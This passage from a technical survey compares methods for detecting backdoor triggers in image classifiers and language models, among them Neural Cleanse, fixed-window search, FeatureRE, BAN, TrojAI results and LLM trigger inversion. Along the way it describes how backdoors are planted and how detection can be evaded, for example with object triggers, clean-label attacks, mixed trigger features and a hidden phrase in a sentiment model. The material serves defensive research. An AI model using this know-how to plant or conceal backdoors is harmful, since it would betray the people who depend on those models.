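| Butterfly | CIFAR-10 | 150 | 98.0 | 67.8 | 26.3 | 87.6 |
| Rainbow | CIFAR-10 | 150 | 96.4 | 96.0 | 29.1 | 23.6 |
| Bug and butterfly | CIFAR-10 | 150 | 98.0 | 81.7 | 60.2 | 99.0 |
| Gas tank | CIFAR-10 | 150 | 97.9 | 91.4 | 46.0 | 32.0 |
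| Marmot | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 69.0 | 83.0 |
| Tennis ball | Oxford-IIIT (pets) | 50 | 84.0 | 78.0 | 62.0 | 28.0 |
| Bullet holes | SVHN (house numbers) | 500 | 91.4 | 41.7 | 20.7 | 67.2 |
| Sunglasses | PubFig (faces) | 40 | 93.3 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 80.0 |

Xiang and colleagues' conclusion that most of the damaged triggers still work well is fair for the milder crop, where seven of the nine attacks succeeded at least two-thirds of the time. With the smaller crop, only four succeeded on more than half of the images. Some of the figures are also based on few photographs. PubFig has 495 test images of 33 people, or 15 per person, so the 26.7% success rate for cropped sunglasses probably means four of 15 photographs.

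Their explanation is that a network learns an object by its key features, which take up much less space than the whole object. A crop around the center can easily cut those features off. For example, the bullet holes are scattered, so a central crop removes many of them, and cropping a pair of sunglasses removes the outer parts of both lenses. So the low figures show that the center is sometimes not enough, but a different part of the same size might still work.

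### Searching within a fixed window

Xiang and colleagues built a detector on these two properties. For every class pair, it uses a window of the same size and finds the largest share of images from the first class that a pattern inside the window can cause to be misclassified as the second. They call this share the maximum achievable misclassification fraction (MAMF). The detector compares MAMFs across class pairs, whereas RE compares the sizes of patterns.

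To run the detector, the defender needs the trained network and some clean images from every class. Let Cₛ be the set of clean images of class s that the network classifies correctly, and let M be a mask that is 1 inside a square window of width w and 0 elsewhere.

1. Place the window at the same position in every image. Xiang and colleagues used the top left corner.
2. For a class pair (s, t), adjust the window's contents v by gradient steps to maximize the total probability that the network assigns to the target class:

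   maximize over v: the sum over x in Cₛ of pₜ((1 − M) · x + M · v)

3. With the best contents found, v*, record the share of images that move to the target class:

   ρ(s, t, w) = the share of x in Cₛ for which f((1 − M) · x + M · v*) = t

4. Repeat this for several window widths, and average the results to get one score for the class pair.
5. Report an attack if the highest score among all class pairs is above a threshold. The pair with that score gives the source class and the target class.

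The mask is a window fixed in advance, so the search only has to find its contents. The window's position shouldn't matter if the network responds to the object wherever it appears. For the butterfly attack, Xiang and colleagues moved the window to each of the other three corners and still found a large gap between the attacked network and a clean one.

The window widths range from 8% to 22% of the image's width. On 32 by 32 pixel images, the windows are squares three to seven pixels wide, covering between 0.9% and 4.8% of the image. A much larger window would cause false alarms, because the search could paint a recognizable picture of the target class in it. For example, even a clean network would classify many dog photographs as cats if a small cat were painted into them.

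Xiang and colleagues applied the detector to the nine attacked networks and nine clean counterparts. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated the two groups, and the attacker's pair scored highest in every attacked network. The detector also caught versions of the bug, butterfly and rainbow attacks in which all nine non-target classes were source classes.

A search can do much better than a crop. The bullet holes and sunglasses rarely worked when cropped to 36%, but in both attacked networks the search found window contents that moved about 80% or more of the source-class images, averaged over the window widths. The contents can be anything that produces the features the network learned from the object, not only a piece of the object.

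Nine clean networks are too few to establish a false alarm rate. Even if the detector wrongly flagged a quarter of all clean networks, it would have about a 7.5% chance of flagging none of the nine. The range of good thresholds comes from the same 18 networks, so a new dataset might need a different threshold.

Having too few clean images can also cause false alarms. With ten or fewer per class, the search can find window contents that move nearly all of them to another class even in a clean network, since a small group is easier to move than a large one. The sunglasses test used only nine images per class, and the clean network's score rose quickly as the window grew, although a gap remained between it and the backdoored network's score. Xiang and colleagues suggest a lower threshold when images are scarce, but that would produce more false alarms, so they may have meant a higher one.

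They also expect trouble with classes that the network naturally confuses, for the same reason as in the size test. The amount of computation could be another obstacle, since five window widths require 450 searches on CIFAR-10 and 49,500 on CIFAR-100.

### Why a limit on area still works

The search can use any valid colors inside its window, so a seven-by-seven pattern can have an L2 norm of up to about 12.1, roughly ten times the average for clean pairs in the chessboard experiment. The detector does not use the norm. It relies on a small area being enough to activate the backdoor but not enough to move most images between two classes not involved in the attack.

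The number of covered pixels is closely related to the L0 norm. Objects have a large L2 norm because they change each covered value a great deal, but many have a small L0 norm. An image-wide chessboard has a smaller L2 norm than an object but a larger L0 norm. Even the faint one changes 1,536 color values, while the seven-by-seven window contains 147. Neither norm suits both kinds of trigger, and Xiang and colleagues recommend running their two post-training detectors side by side.

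The original prediction about RE is therefore better justified for objects than for strong chessboards, which a defense can detect by finding a weak copy with a small L2 norm. A small piece of an object may also activate the backdoor, but its L2 norm can still be large. A defense that measures L2 could miss a piece that a defense limiting the area would find.

### Finding the poisoned photographs

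The window search is a post-training detector that identifies a source class and a target class, but not which training images contain the object. A cleansing defender could probably run it without trusted images by using the images labeled as the source class, as RE does. But a defender who learns that someone has relabeled chihuahuas as Abyssinian cats still has to find the relabeled images. The window's contents may not look like a tennis ball, and subtracting them wouldn't remove a ball elsewhere in the picture.

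Older cleansing defenses don't need to reconstruct the trigger, but they have performed poorly when the trigger is a real object. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports that the spectral signature defense found only about 40% of the poisoned images. Activation clustering found 24% to 65%, with false positive rates of 58% to 74%. The activations for images with physical triggers overlapped heavily with those for clean images.

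Cluster impurity could have a different problem because it relies on blurring, which affects some triggers much more than others. When Xiang and colleagues used blurring to detect triggers in test images, it changed the labels of 87.4% of the images with a butterfly and 20.3% of clean ones. With a tennis ball, it changed the labels of only 4.0% of the images with the ball, compared with 12.0% of clean ones. In the tennis ball case, a cleansing rule based on label changes would remove more clean photographs than poisoned ones.

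Research on objects as triggers has also lacked data, because it needs many photographs that show both a suitable object and the thing to be classified. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched existing collections such as ImageNet for these photographs, which can be relabeled to make a poisoned training set. They describe physical triggers as different enough from digital ones to resist all defenses aimed at digital triggers.

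Newer cleansing methods avoid searching for a trigger. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents Telltale, which records how the network's error on each training image changes during training. It keeps the part of the record after training has settled, separates it into slow and fast fluctuations, and uses clustering to find images with an unusual mixture of the two. Telltale found at least 95.52% of the poisoned images in every test and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of the clean ones. It needs no trusted images and makes no assumption about the trigger's shape, position or norm. These figures are the worst results across many kinds of trigger and data, and they don't measure how well the method detects object triggers in particular.

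Another approach relies on the fact that a chihuahua with a tennis ball still looks like a chihuahua. In LABOR, a method from *Just a little human intelligence feedback!* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the defender groups the training images by appearance, without using their labels, and people name each group. The method flags images whose group disagrees with the prediction of a classifier trained on the suspect data. The chihuahua should be grouped with other chihuahuas, while the backdoored classifier calls it an Abyssinian. The size of the ball should matter little unless it changes the grouping. Telling individual people apart this way would probably be harder than telling dogs from cats.

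A defense can also look for the trigger directly, as *From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2025) does. The method shows each training image to five AI models that can interpret pictures and asks them about patches, unnatural makeup and accessories that seem digitally inserted. It treats the image as poisoned if at least three models report something suspicious. The paper reports 100% accuracy. Its visible trigger, makeup, replaces pixels under a mask, as a pasted object does.

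The test used only 100 images from each of three datasets, with 10 to 17 poisoned images in each hundred. A method that misses one poisoned image in six would still have nearly a 5% chance of finding all 17. Real sunglasses could also be harder to detect than pasted makeup, because a photograph of someone wearing them contains nothing that looks inserted. The models receive each image without its label, so they can't detect a mismatch between a face and a name.

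*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* describes an attack that leaves the labels correct and makes only imperceptible changes to the training images, while a real object activates the backdoor later. A defender who searched the training set for trigger objects or wrong labels would find nothing. Luo and colleagues built LABOR only for mislabeled images and suggest combining it with other defenses.

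Repainting could replace subtraction for objects that do appear in the training images. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a method that protects a deployed model from triggers in incoming images. TRIM divides an image into regions, skips those above a certain area, and repaints each of the others in turn to match its surroundings. If repainting a region changes the predicted label, TRIM treats that region as a possible trigger. It then repaints all such regions together and runs the model again. In the best case, this reduced the attack success rate to 1.16%.

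TRIM doesn't cleanse training sets, but a defender could apply the same test to every image with the target label. The test would find the ball separately in each photograph, so the ball's position and norm wouldn't matter. The defender could also remove clean images by mistake, since repainting a cat's face might change the label too, and the area limit only reduces that risk. The test might also miss a trigger made of two objects. If a bug and a butterfly are each enough to activate the backdoor, repainting one leaves the other, and the label stays the same.

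## How trigger size affects other searches for the smallest trigger

RE is one of several methods that search for the smallest change that activates a backdoor. The others inspect trained models instead of cleansing training sets, so their results concern detecting attacks and sometimes repairing the model. These results still help in judging the prediction about RE, because researchers have tested the other methods on pasted squares, some covering a third of the image or more, and Xiang and colleagues didn't test RE on such squares.

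### Searching for the smallest mask

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced the best known of these detectors. Neural Cleanse takes each class in turn as the possible target and searches for a mask m and a pattern v that together move clean images of all other classes into it. The mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so the search can follow a gradient. For target class t, the problem is:

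minimize over m and v: [average over clean images x of −log pₜ((1 − m) · x + m · v)] + λ · ‖m‖₁

The first term is low when the network assigns the altered images to the target class. The second is the sum of the mask's values, which equals the number of covered pixels if every value is 0 or 1. Neural Cleanse therefore measures a trigger's size by its area, not by how much it changes the covered pixels. It adjusts λ during the search so that the network assigns more than 99% of the altered images to the target class.

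Unlike RE, Neural Cleanse has an explicit penalty on size. It also needs only one search per class, not one per class pair.

The K searches give K mask sizes. Neural Cleanse finds their median, then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. Each class gets a score:

anomaly index = |‖m‖₁ − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class counts as a backdoor target if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. If the median size is 100 and the MAD is 15, the test flags any class whose mask is smaller than about 56. If the MAD is more than about a third of the median, the test can't flag anything, because even a mask of size zero would have an index below 2.

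Wang and colleagues justify the method with the same inequality that supports RE's size test, that the smallest mask that works can't be larger than the attacker's trigger. So when the trigger is large, the estimated mask may be large or small.

### Small estimates of large triggers

Both outcomes occur in the tests by Wang and colleagues. They planted white squares covering roughly 1% of the image in four networks. They also obtained two face-recognition networks from an earlier project, Trojan Attack, with triggers that cover 7% of the image. All six networks had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The table compares the L1 norms of the real and recovered trigger masks.

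| Network | Real trigger | Recovered mask | Recovered size as share of real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 16 | 12.0 | 75 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 16 | 14.7 | 92 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 91 |
| PubFig (faces) | 576 | 171.1 | 30 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 3,481 | 311.2 | 9 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 3,598 | 574.2 | 16 |

The masks recovered for the two largest triggers were the least complete, and they appeared in a different part of the image from the real triggers. Detection still worked because smaller masks stand out more, but these errors made the recovered triggers less useful for repairing the networks.

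One repair removes the neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger. In the Trojan Square network, removing 30% of the neurons in one layer cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A filter that looks for the same neuron activity in incoming images also let some real triggers through. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it missed 4.3% and 28.5% of the images with real triggers in the two Trojan Attack networks, compared with under 1.63% in the other four.

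RE's strength test showed the same difference between detecting an attack and using the estimate. But trigger size may not be the cause here. Wang and colleagues point out that Trojan Attack plants its backdoor by retuning particular neurons, which many different patterns can then activate.

Retraining the Trojan Square network worked better. Wang and colleagues briefly trained it on correctly labeled images stamped with the recovered trigger, which reduced the real trigger's success rate from 99.9% to 3.7%. However, training on clean images alone reduced it to 10.9%, so the result is weak evidence that the recovered trigger was a good copy of the real one.

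### Increasing the size until detection fails

In tests on traffic signs, Wang and colleagues also enlarged the trigger, a white square, from 4 × 4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16 × 16 (25%). The recovered mask grew with the square. Beyond 14 × 14 pixels (about 19% of the image), the mask was as large as those for clean classes, and the anomaly index fell below 2.

Xiang and colleagues predicted this failure for RE but didn't find it with their chessboards. One possible reason for the difference, which Wang and colleagues didn't test, is that part of a white square is a smaller white patch. Many clean training images contain white patches and have correct labels, so the network may learn to ignore patches much smaller than the trigger. Clean photographs contain nothing like a faint chessboard, so training doesn't teach the network to ignore one.

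The largest trigger that Neural Cleanse can detect depends on the dataset. It detected triggers covering up to 18% of the image on MNIST and up to 39% on YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues say that the limit depends mainly on the size of the masks for clean classes, and that these masks are larger when there are more classes. The results fit this explanation only loosely. YouTube Face has 1,283 classes and by far the highest limit, but the traffic sign dataset has 43 classes and nearly the same limit as MNIST, which has ten.

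Rah and Cho (2025), in *Reliable backdoor attack detection for various size of backdoor triggers*, found a much lower limit on MNIST. They added a white square to images of nines, relabeled those images as zeros, and ran 50 tests for each square size. The table shows how many tests detected the backdoor.

| Square | Share of image (%) | Neural Cleanse | Rah and Cho's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.1 | 48 | 48 |
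| 2 × 2 | 0.5 | 49 | 49 |
| 3 × 3 | 1.1 | 49 | 48 |
| 4 × 4 | 2.0 | 47 | 48 |
| 8 × 8 | 8.2 | 0 | 49 |
| 16 × 16 | 32.7 | 0 | 47 |

Neural Cleanse failed completely on a trigger covering 8% of the image in Rah and Cho's tests, whereas the original paper reports success up to 18%. The difference may come from the source classes. Rah and Cho poisoned only nines, and they describe Neural Cleanse as searching from images of nines. Turning nines into another digit should take fewer pixels than turning all the other digits into it, so the masks for clean classes would be smaller, and the backdoored class's mask would stop standing out at a smaller trigger size. Rah and Cho also poisoned only 3% of the data, compared with 10% to 20% in the original tests. They tried no sizes between 4 × 4 and 8 × 8, so the size at which Neural Cleanse starts to fail could be anywhere in that range.

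### Changing triggered images back

Rah and Cho's method reverses the direction of the search. It starts with an image of a nine that contains the trigger and that the network classifies as a zero, then finds the smallest change that would make the network classify it as each of the other digits. Because the image still shows a nine, the change needed to get it classified as a nine should be unusually small, whatever the size of the trigger. The method uses the same anomaly index, and it detected at least 94% of the backdoors at every trigger size.

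Unlike RE's search, which stops once adding the pattern works, this one continues until the triggered image loses its target label.

However, the method needs an image with the trigger. A post-training defender normally has none, while a cleansing defender has hundreds mixed in with clean images. The cleansing defender could apply the search to every image with the target label, but Rah and Cho report results only for images with triggers, so the false alarm rate on clean images is unknown. A clean nine that the network misclassifies as a zero would probably produce the same signal, since a small change should be enough to correct the mistake. An ambiguous zero might also need only a small change to be classified as a six.

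### When the recovered trigger looks nothing like the real one

White squares are simple shapes in a fixed position. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) tested Neural Cleanse on a face-recognition network with sunglasses as the trigger. Neural Cleanse recovered triggers that didn't match the sunglasses in size, shape or color.

Veldanda and Garg then used Neural Cleanse to repair this network and several others. For the sunglasses, they had to supply the target class. The repair lowered the attack success rate from almost 100% to 38.1%, so the recovered triggers had some of the same effect on the network as the sunglasses, but not enough to remove the backdoor. A sticky note on traffic signs is closer to the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse is designed for. Neural Cleanse found that backdoor's target class without help, and the repair lowered the success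 rate from 99.8% to 12.4%.

Veldanda and Garg attribute the poor match to the assumption that triggers are small and form a single piece. But they don't say how much of the image the sunglasses cover, and Wang and colleagues had detected squares covering up to 39% of the image on the same face dataset, so size alone may not explain the result. Another network had three triggers for one target class: lipstick, colored eyebrows and sunglasses. The repair lowered the success rate of that network's sunglasses trigger to 8.7%, again with the target class supplied.

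The repair failed on a trigger made of a yellow triangle and a red square, which works only when both shapes are present. The attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time afterward, almost the same rate as before. Neural Cleanse's objective allows a mask in separate pieces, so a mask covering both shapes would have been a valid solution. The search may have trouble finding it because neither shape has any effect on its own.

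### Why the nine object attacks don't isolate size

Neural Cleanse caught two of the nine object attacks by Xiang and colleagues, those with the butterfly and the tennis ball. Each of the nine attacks had a single source class, but the standard version of Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that moves images from every class to the target. The seven misses may therefore not be due to the size of the objects.

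The inequality behind Neural Cleanse no longer holds when a trigger works on only some classes. The method searches for a mask that works for all breeds, so a tennis ball that makes the network misclassify only chihuahuas isn't a solution. The smallest mask that works for all breeds could be larger than the ball, even if the ball is small. Xiang and colleagues attribute the two successes to collateral damage, the backdoor's effect on classes that the attacker hadn't chosen.

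Object size doesn't explain the results either. Xiang and colleagues describe both the bug and the butterfly as modest in size and near the edge of the image, but Neural Cleanse detected only the butterfly.

Neural Cleanse's joint search for a mask and a pattern was also sensitive to the choice of λ. On CIFAR-10, too large a λ produced a small mask that moved too few images to the target class, while too small a λ produced a large pattern unrelated to the object used as the trigger. Xiang and colleagues chose λ separately for each attack to give Neural Cleanse its best chance, which a real defender couldn't do.

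Xiang and colleagues could have made the comparison fairer in two ways. One was to run Neural Cleanse separately for each class pair, which takes K times as much computation. Wang and colleagues had already proposed this, and it detected a single-pair backdoor on MNIST. The other was to run Neural Cleanse on the three object attacks with nine source classes, which would have suited it, but Xiang and colleagues reported only their own detector's results on those attacks.

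### Moving the search from pixels to features

Some triggers have no small mask. A color filter like those in photo apps changes nearly every pixel, and by a different amount in each image. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), instead searched among the network's features, the values it computes in its internal layers. They observed that a trigger pushes certain features to nearly the same values whatever else is in the image.

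Their detector, FeatureRE, splits the network at its last convolutional layer. Call the part before the split A and the part after it B. The detector trains a small image-editing network, F, to act as the trigger, and at the same time looks for a mask m that selects the features the trigger controls. With u as the average value of those features in the edited images, the problem is:

minimize over F and m: the classification loss of B((1 − m) · A(x) + m · u) for target class t

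The search limits how much F may change the images, requires the selected features to have similar values in all the edited images, and lets the mask select only about 5% of the features. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the features it finds send more than 80% of images to the target class. Like the fixed-window detector, it sets a size limit in advance and tests what a trigger within that limit can do, so it doesn't need the real trigger to be smaller than the patterns for clean classes.

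FeatureRE correctly classified 93% of networks on average. In a test with color filters as triggers, it detected 18 of 20 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean ones. TABOR, an extension of Neural Cleanse, detected five of the 20 backdoored networks, and another pixel-based method, K-Arm, detected none.

The limit on how much F may change an image still involves a compromise between missed backdoors and false alarms. When Wang, Mei and colleagues raised the limit on mean squared change from 0.05 to 0.35, FeatureRE caught all 20 backdoored networks instead of 18 but wrongly flagged three clean ones instead of none. An attacker who controls training can also mix the trigger's features with ordinary ones. This reduced FeatureRE's detection accuracy to 65%, but also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%.

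*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looks for backdoors without reconstructing a trigger. It slightly alters the network's weights, choosing the changes that cause the most errors on clean images. These errors spread over many classes in a clean network, but in a backdoored network many of the images are misclassified as the target class, because the altered weights partly activate the backdoor. BAN also uses a feature mask to strengthen this effect.

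Across three network designs on CIFAR-10, BAN was right 97.2% of the time, compared with 72.5% for FeatureRE and 60.6% for Neural Cleanse. Each row of the table covers 20 ResNet-18 networks and shows how many of them each method flagged.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Blended image | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 11 | 15 | 20 |
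| IAD (a different trigger in each image) | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Bpp (coarser colors) | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| None (clean networks) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Neural Cleanse did better than FeatureRE on the simplest attack, BadNets. Xu and colleagues suggest that methods built for more complex triggers look for strong, distinctive features, while BadNets triggers leave weaker ones. This result conflicts with the FeatureRE paper, which reports that the method caught all 20 BadNets networks in its own test on the same dataset and network design.

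Neural Cleanse's perfect score on blended images is more surprising, because a blended trigger covers the whole picture. At a blending strength of 20%, which Chen and colleagues used in some tests, the full trigger would have a mask size of about 205 (0.2 × 1,024). That is slightly larger than the 14 × 14 square (196) at which Neural Cleanse reached its limit on traffic signs. If Xu and colleagues used a similar strength, the search must have found something much smaller than the full trigger, as it did with RE's chessboards.

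Preferring small solutions helps even when a detector searches over a network's features. BTI-DBF, an earlier detector, uses a mask to separate ordinary features from backdoor features but doesn't penalize the mask's size. According to Xu and colleagues, the mask can then grow until it labels every feature as ordinary. BTI-DBF detected five of the 20 BadNets networks and none of the 20 with blended triggers. When Xu and colleagues added a size penalty, it detected 18 of the BadNets networks and all 20 with blended triggers.

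Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), a newer technique described in *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), makes the masks of clean classes a better baseline by penalizing patterns that resemble the natural features of the suspected target class. Without the penalty, a search can get an image of a dog classified as a cat by adding catlike features. The penalty makes the search rely on other features, which should be much harder unless there is a backdoor. *CSO-LLM* reports that adding CSO to Neural Cleanse and to Xiang and colleagues' earlier detector made both more sensitive and reduced false alarms. If the penalty makes the masks of clean classes larger, it should also raise the limit on trigger size.

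### Results from the TrojAI program

TrojAI, the US intelligence research program on backdoors, tested detectors in a series of competitive rounds. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion, which reconstructs a trigger from a trained model, "arguably the most successful approach" in those rounds, especially in later ones with larger models. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, was faster but became much less effective as models grew. The triggers for image classifiers included both polygons and color filters.

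Relying on trigger size early in a search can also cause problems. K-Arm saves time by concentrating on the classes whose estimated triggers are small or shrinking quickly. In one TrojAI network, the target class had the smallest trigger after the first round of optimization. In another, its trigger was still very large after that round and stayed larger than those of many clean classes until the fifth. A search that stopped early and kept only the smallest triggers could have discarded the target class. Neural Cleanse has an optional shortcut of this kind for networks with many classes, although it worked when Wang and colleagues tried it on YouTube Face.

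A small trigger doesn't prove an attack either. In the second round, many clean networks had "natural triggers", small patterns of ordinary features that make the network mistake one class for another. A method called Ex-Ray checks whether a recovered trigger relies on the same features that normally distinguish the two classes, and dismisses the trigger if it does. Adding Ex-Ray improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

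Another method, TopoTrigger, favors triggers with few separate pieces and produces several different candidates for each network. In the first and fourth rounds it did much better than other methods published at the time. The preference for few pieces suits polygons, but it could be a handicap with scattered triggers such as bullet holes.

### What counts as small in a language model

Text has no pixels, so detectors for language models measure a trigger's size in tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes. Miller and Kesidis, two of the three researchers behind RE, have worked on this problem with colleagues. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the model classifies reviews as positive or negative. When the attacker adds the phrase "Tell me seriously." to a negative review, the model classifies it as positive.

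A gradient search doesn't work directly on tokens, because there is nothing halfway between two words. Trying every combination is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token triggers. The method therefore builds triggers one token at a time. It scores each token on its own, keeps the best 20, adds every possible token to each of these in every order, and again keeps the best 20.

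The score rewards triggers that make the model confidently choose the target answer. It penalizes those whose internal representation resembles that of ordinary text with that answer, since words such as "magnificent" make a review sound positive without any backdoor.

Li and colleagues set the maximum length to three tokens, which matches their three-word trigger. In tests on five poisoned and five clean versions of a small model, the scores for the true target answer in the poisoned models were clearly separate from all the others. The method also found the complete phrase, which ranked first among three-token candidates in one poisoned model and second in another.

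For longer triggers, Li and colleagues expect the method to recover only part of the phrase, but think this may be enough to detect the attack. Their results give this some support, since the single word "seriously" was among the top five tokens in all five poisoned models. But they didn't test a trigger longer than the limit, or measure detection with the limit set below three. If a model had learned to respond only to a complete ten-word phrase, the search would get little signal from parts of the phrase, much as with the network that needed both the triangle and the square.

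Raising the limit takes much more computation because the method tries every order of the tokens. The last step tests up to 3.6 million candidates (20 × 30,000 × 6) for a three-token trigger and up to 72 million for a five-token trigger, each on 50 reviews.

Trigger length also can't reveal an attack the way pattern size does for images, because one word can easily change the apparent sentiment of a review even in a clean model. When Li and colleagues (2026) ranked single tokens in a poisoned model only by how strongly they produced a positive answer, ordinary words such as "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th. With a CSO penalty designed for language models, "seriously" rose to second place.

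The 2026 method also builds triggers one token at a time. A companion version searches over token embeddings, where it can use gradients. A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has over three quadrillion possible three-token triggers.

Both papers deal with models that choose from a fixed set of answers. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models in general, where a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation and may have no fixed wording. But they report that in a 2024 round, a method that looks for memorized text separated the backdoored models from the clean ones perfectly. It measures how much the preceding words raise the probability the model assigns to a passage. The method doesn't require the trigger to be short, but it assumes that the model has memorized the trigger and its response as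 a rare sequence of words.
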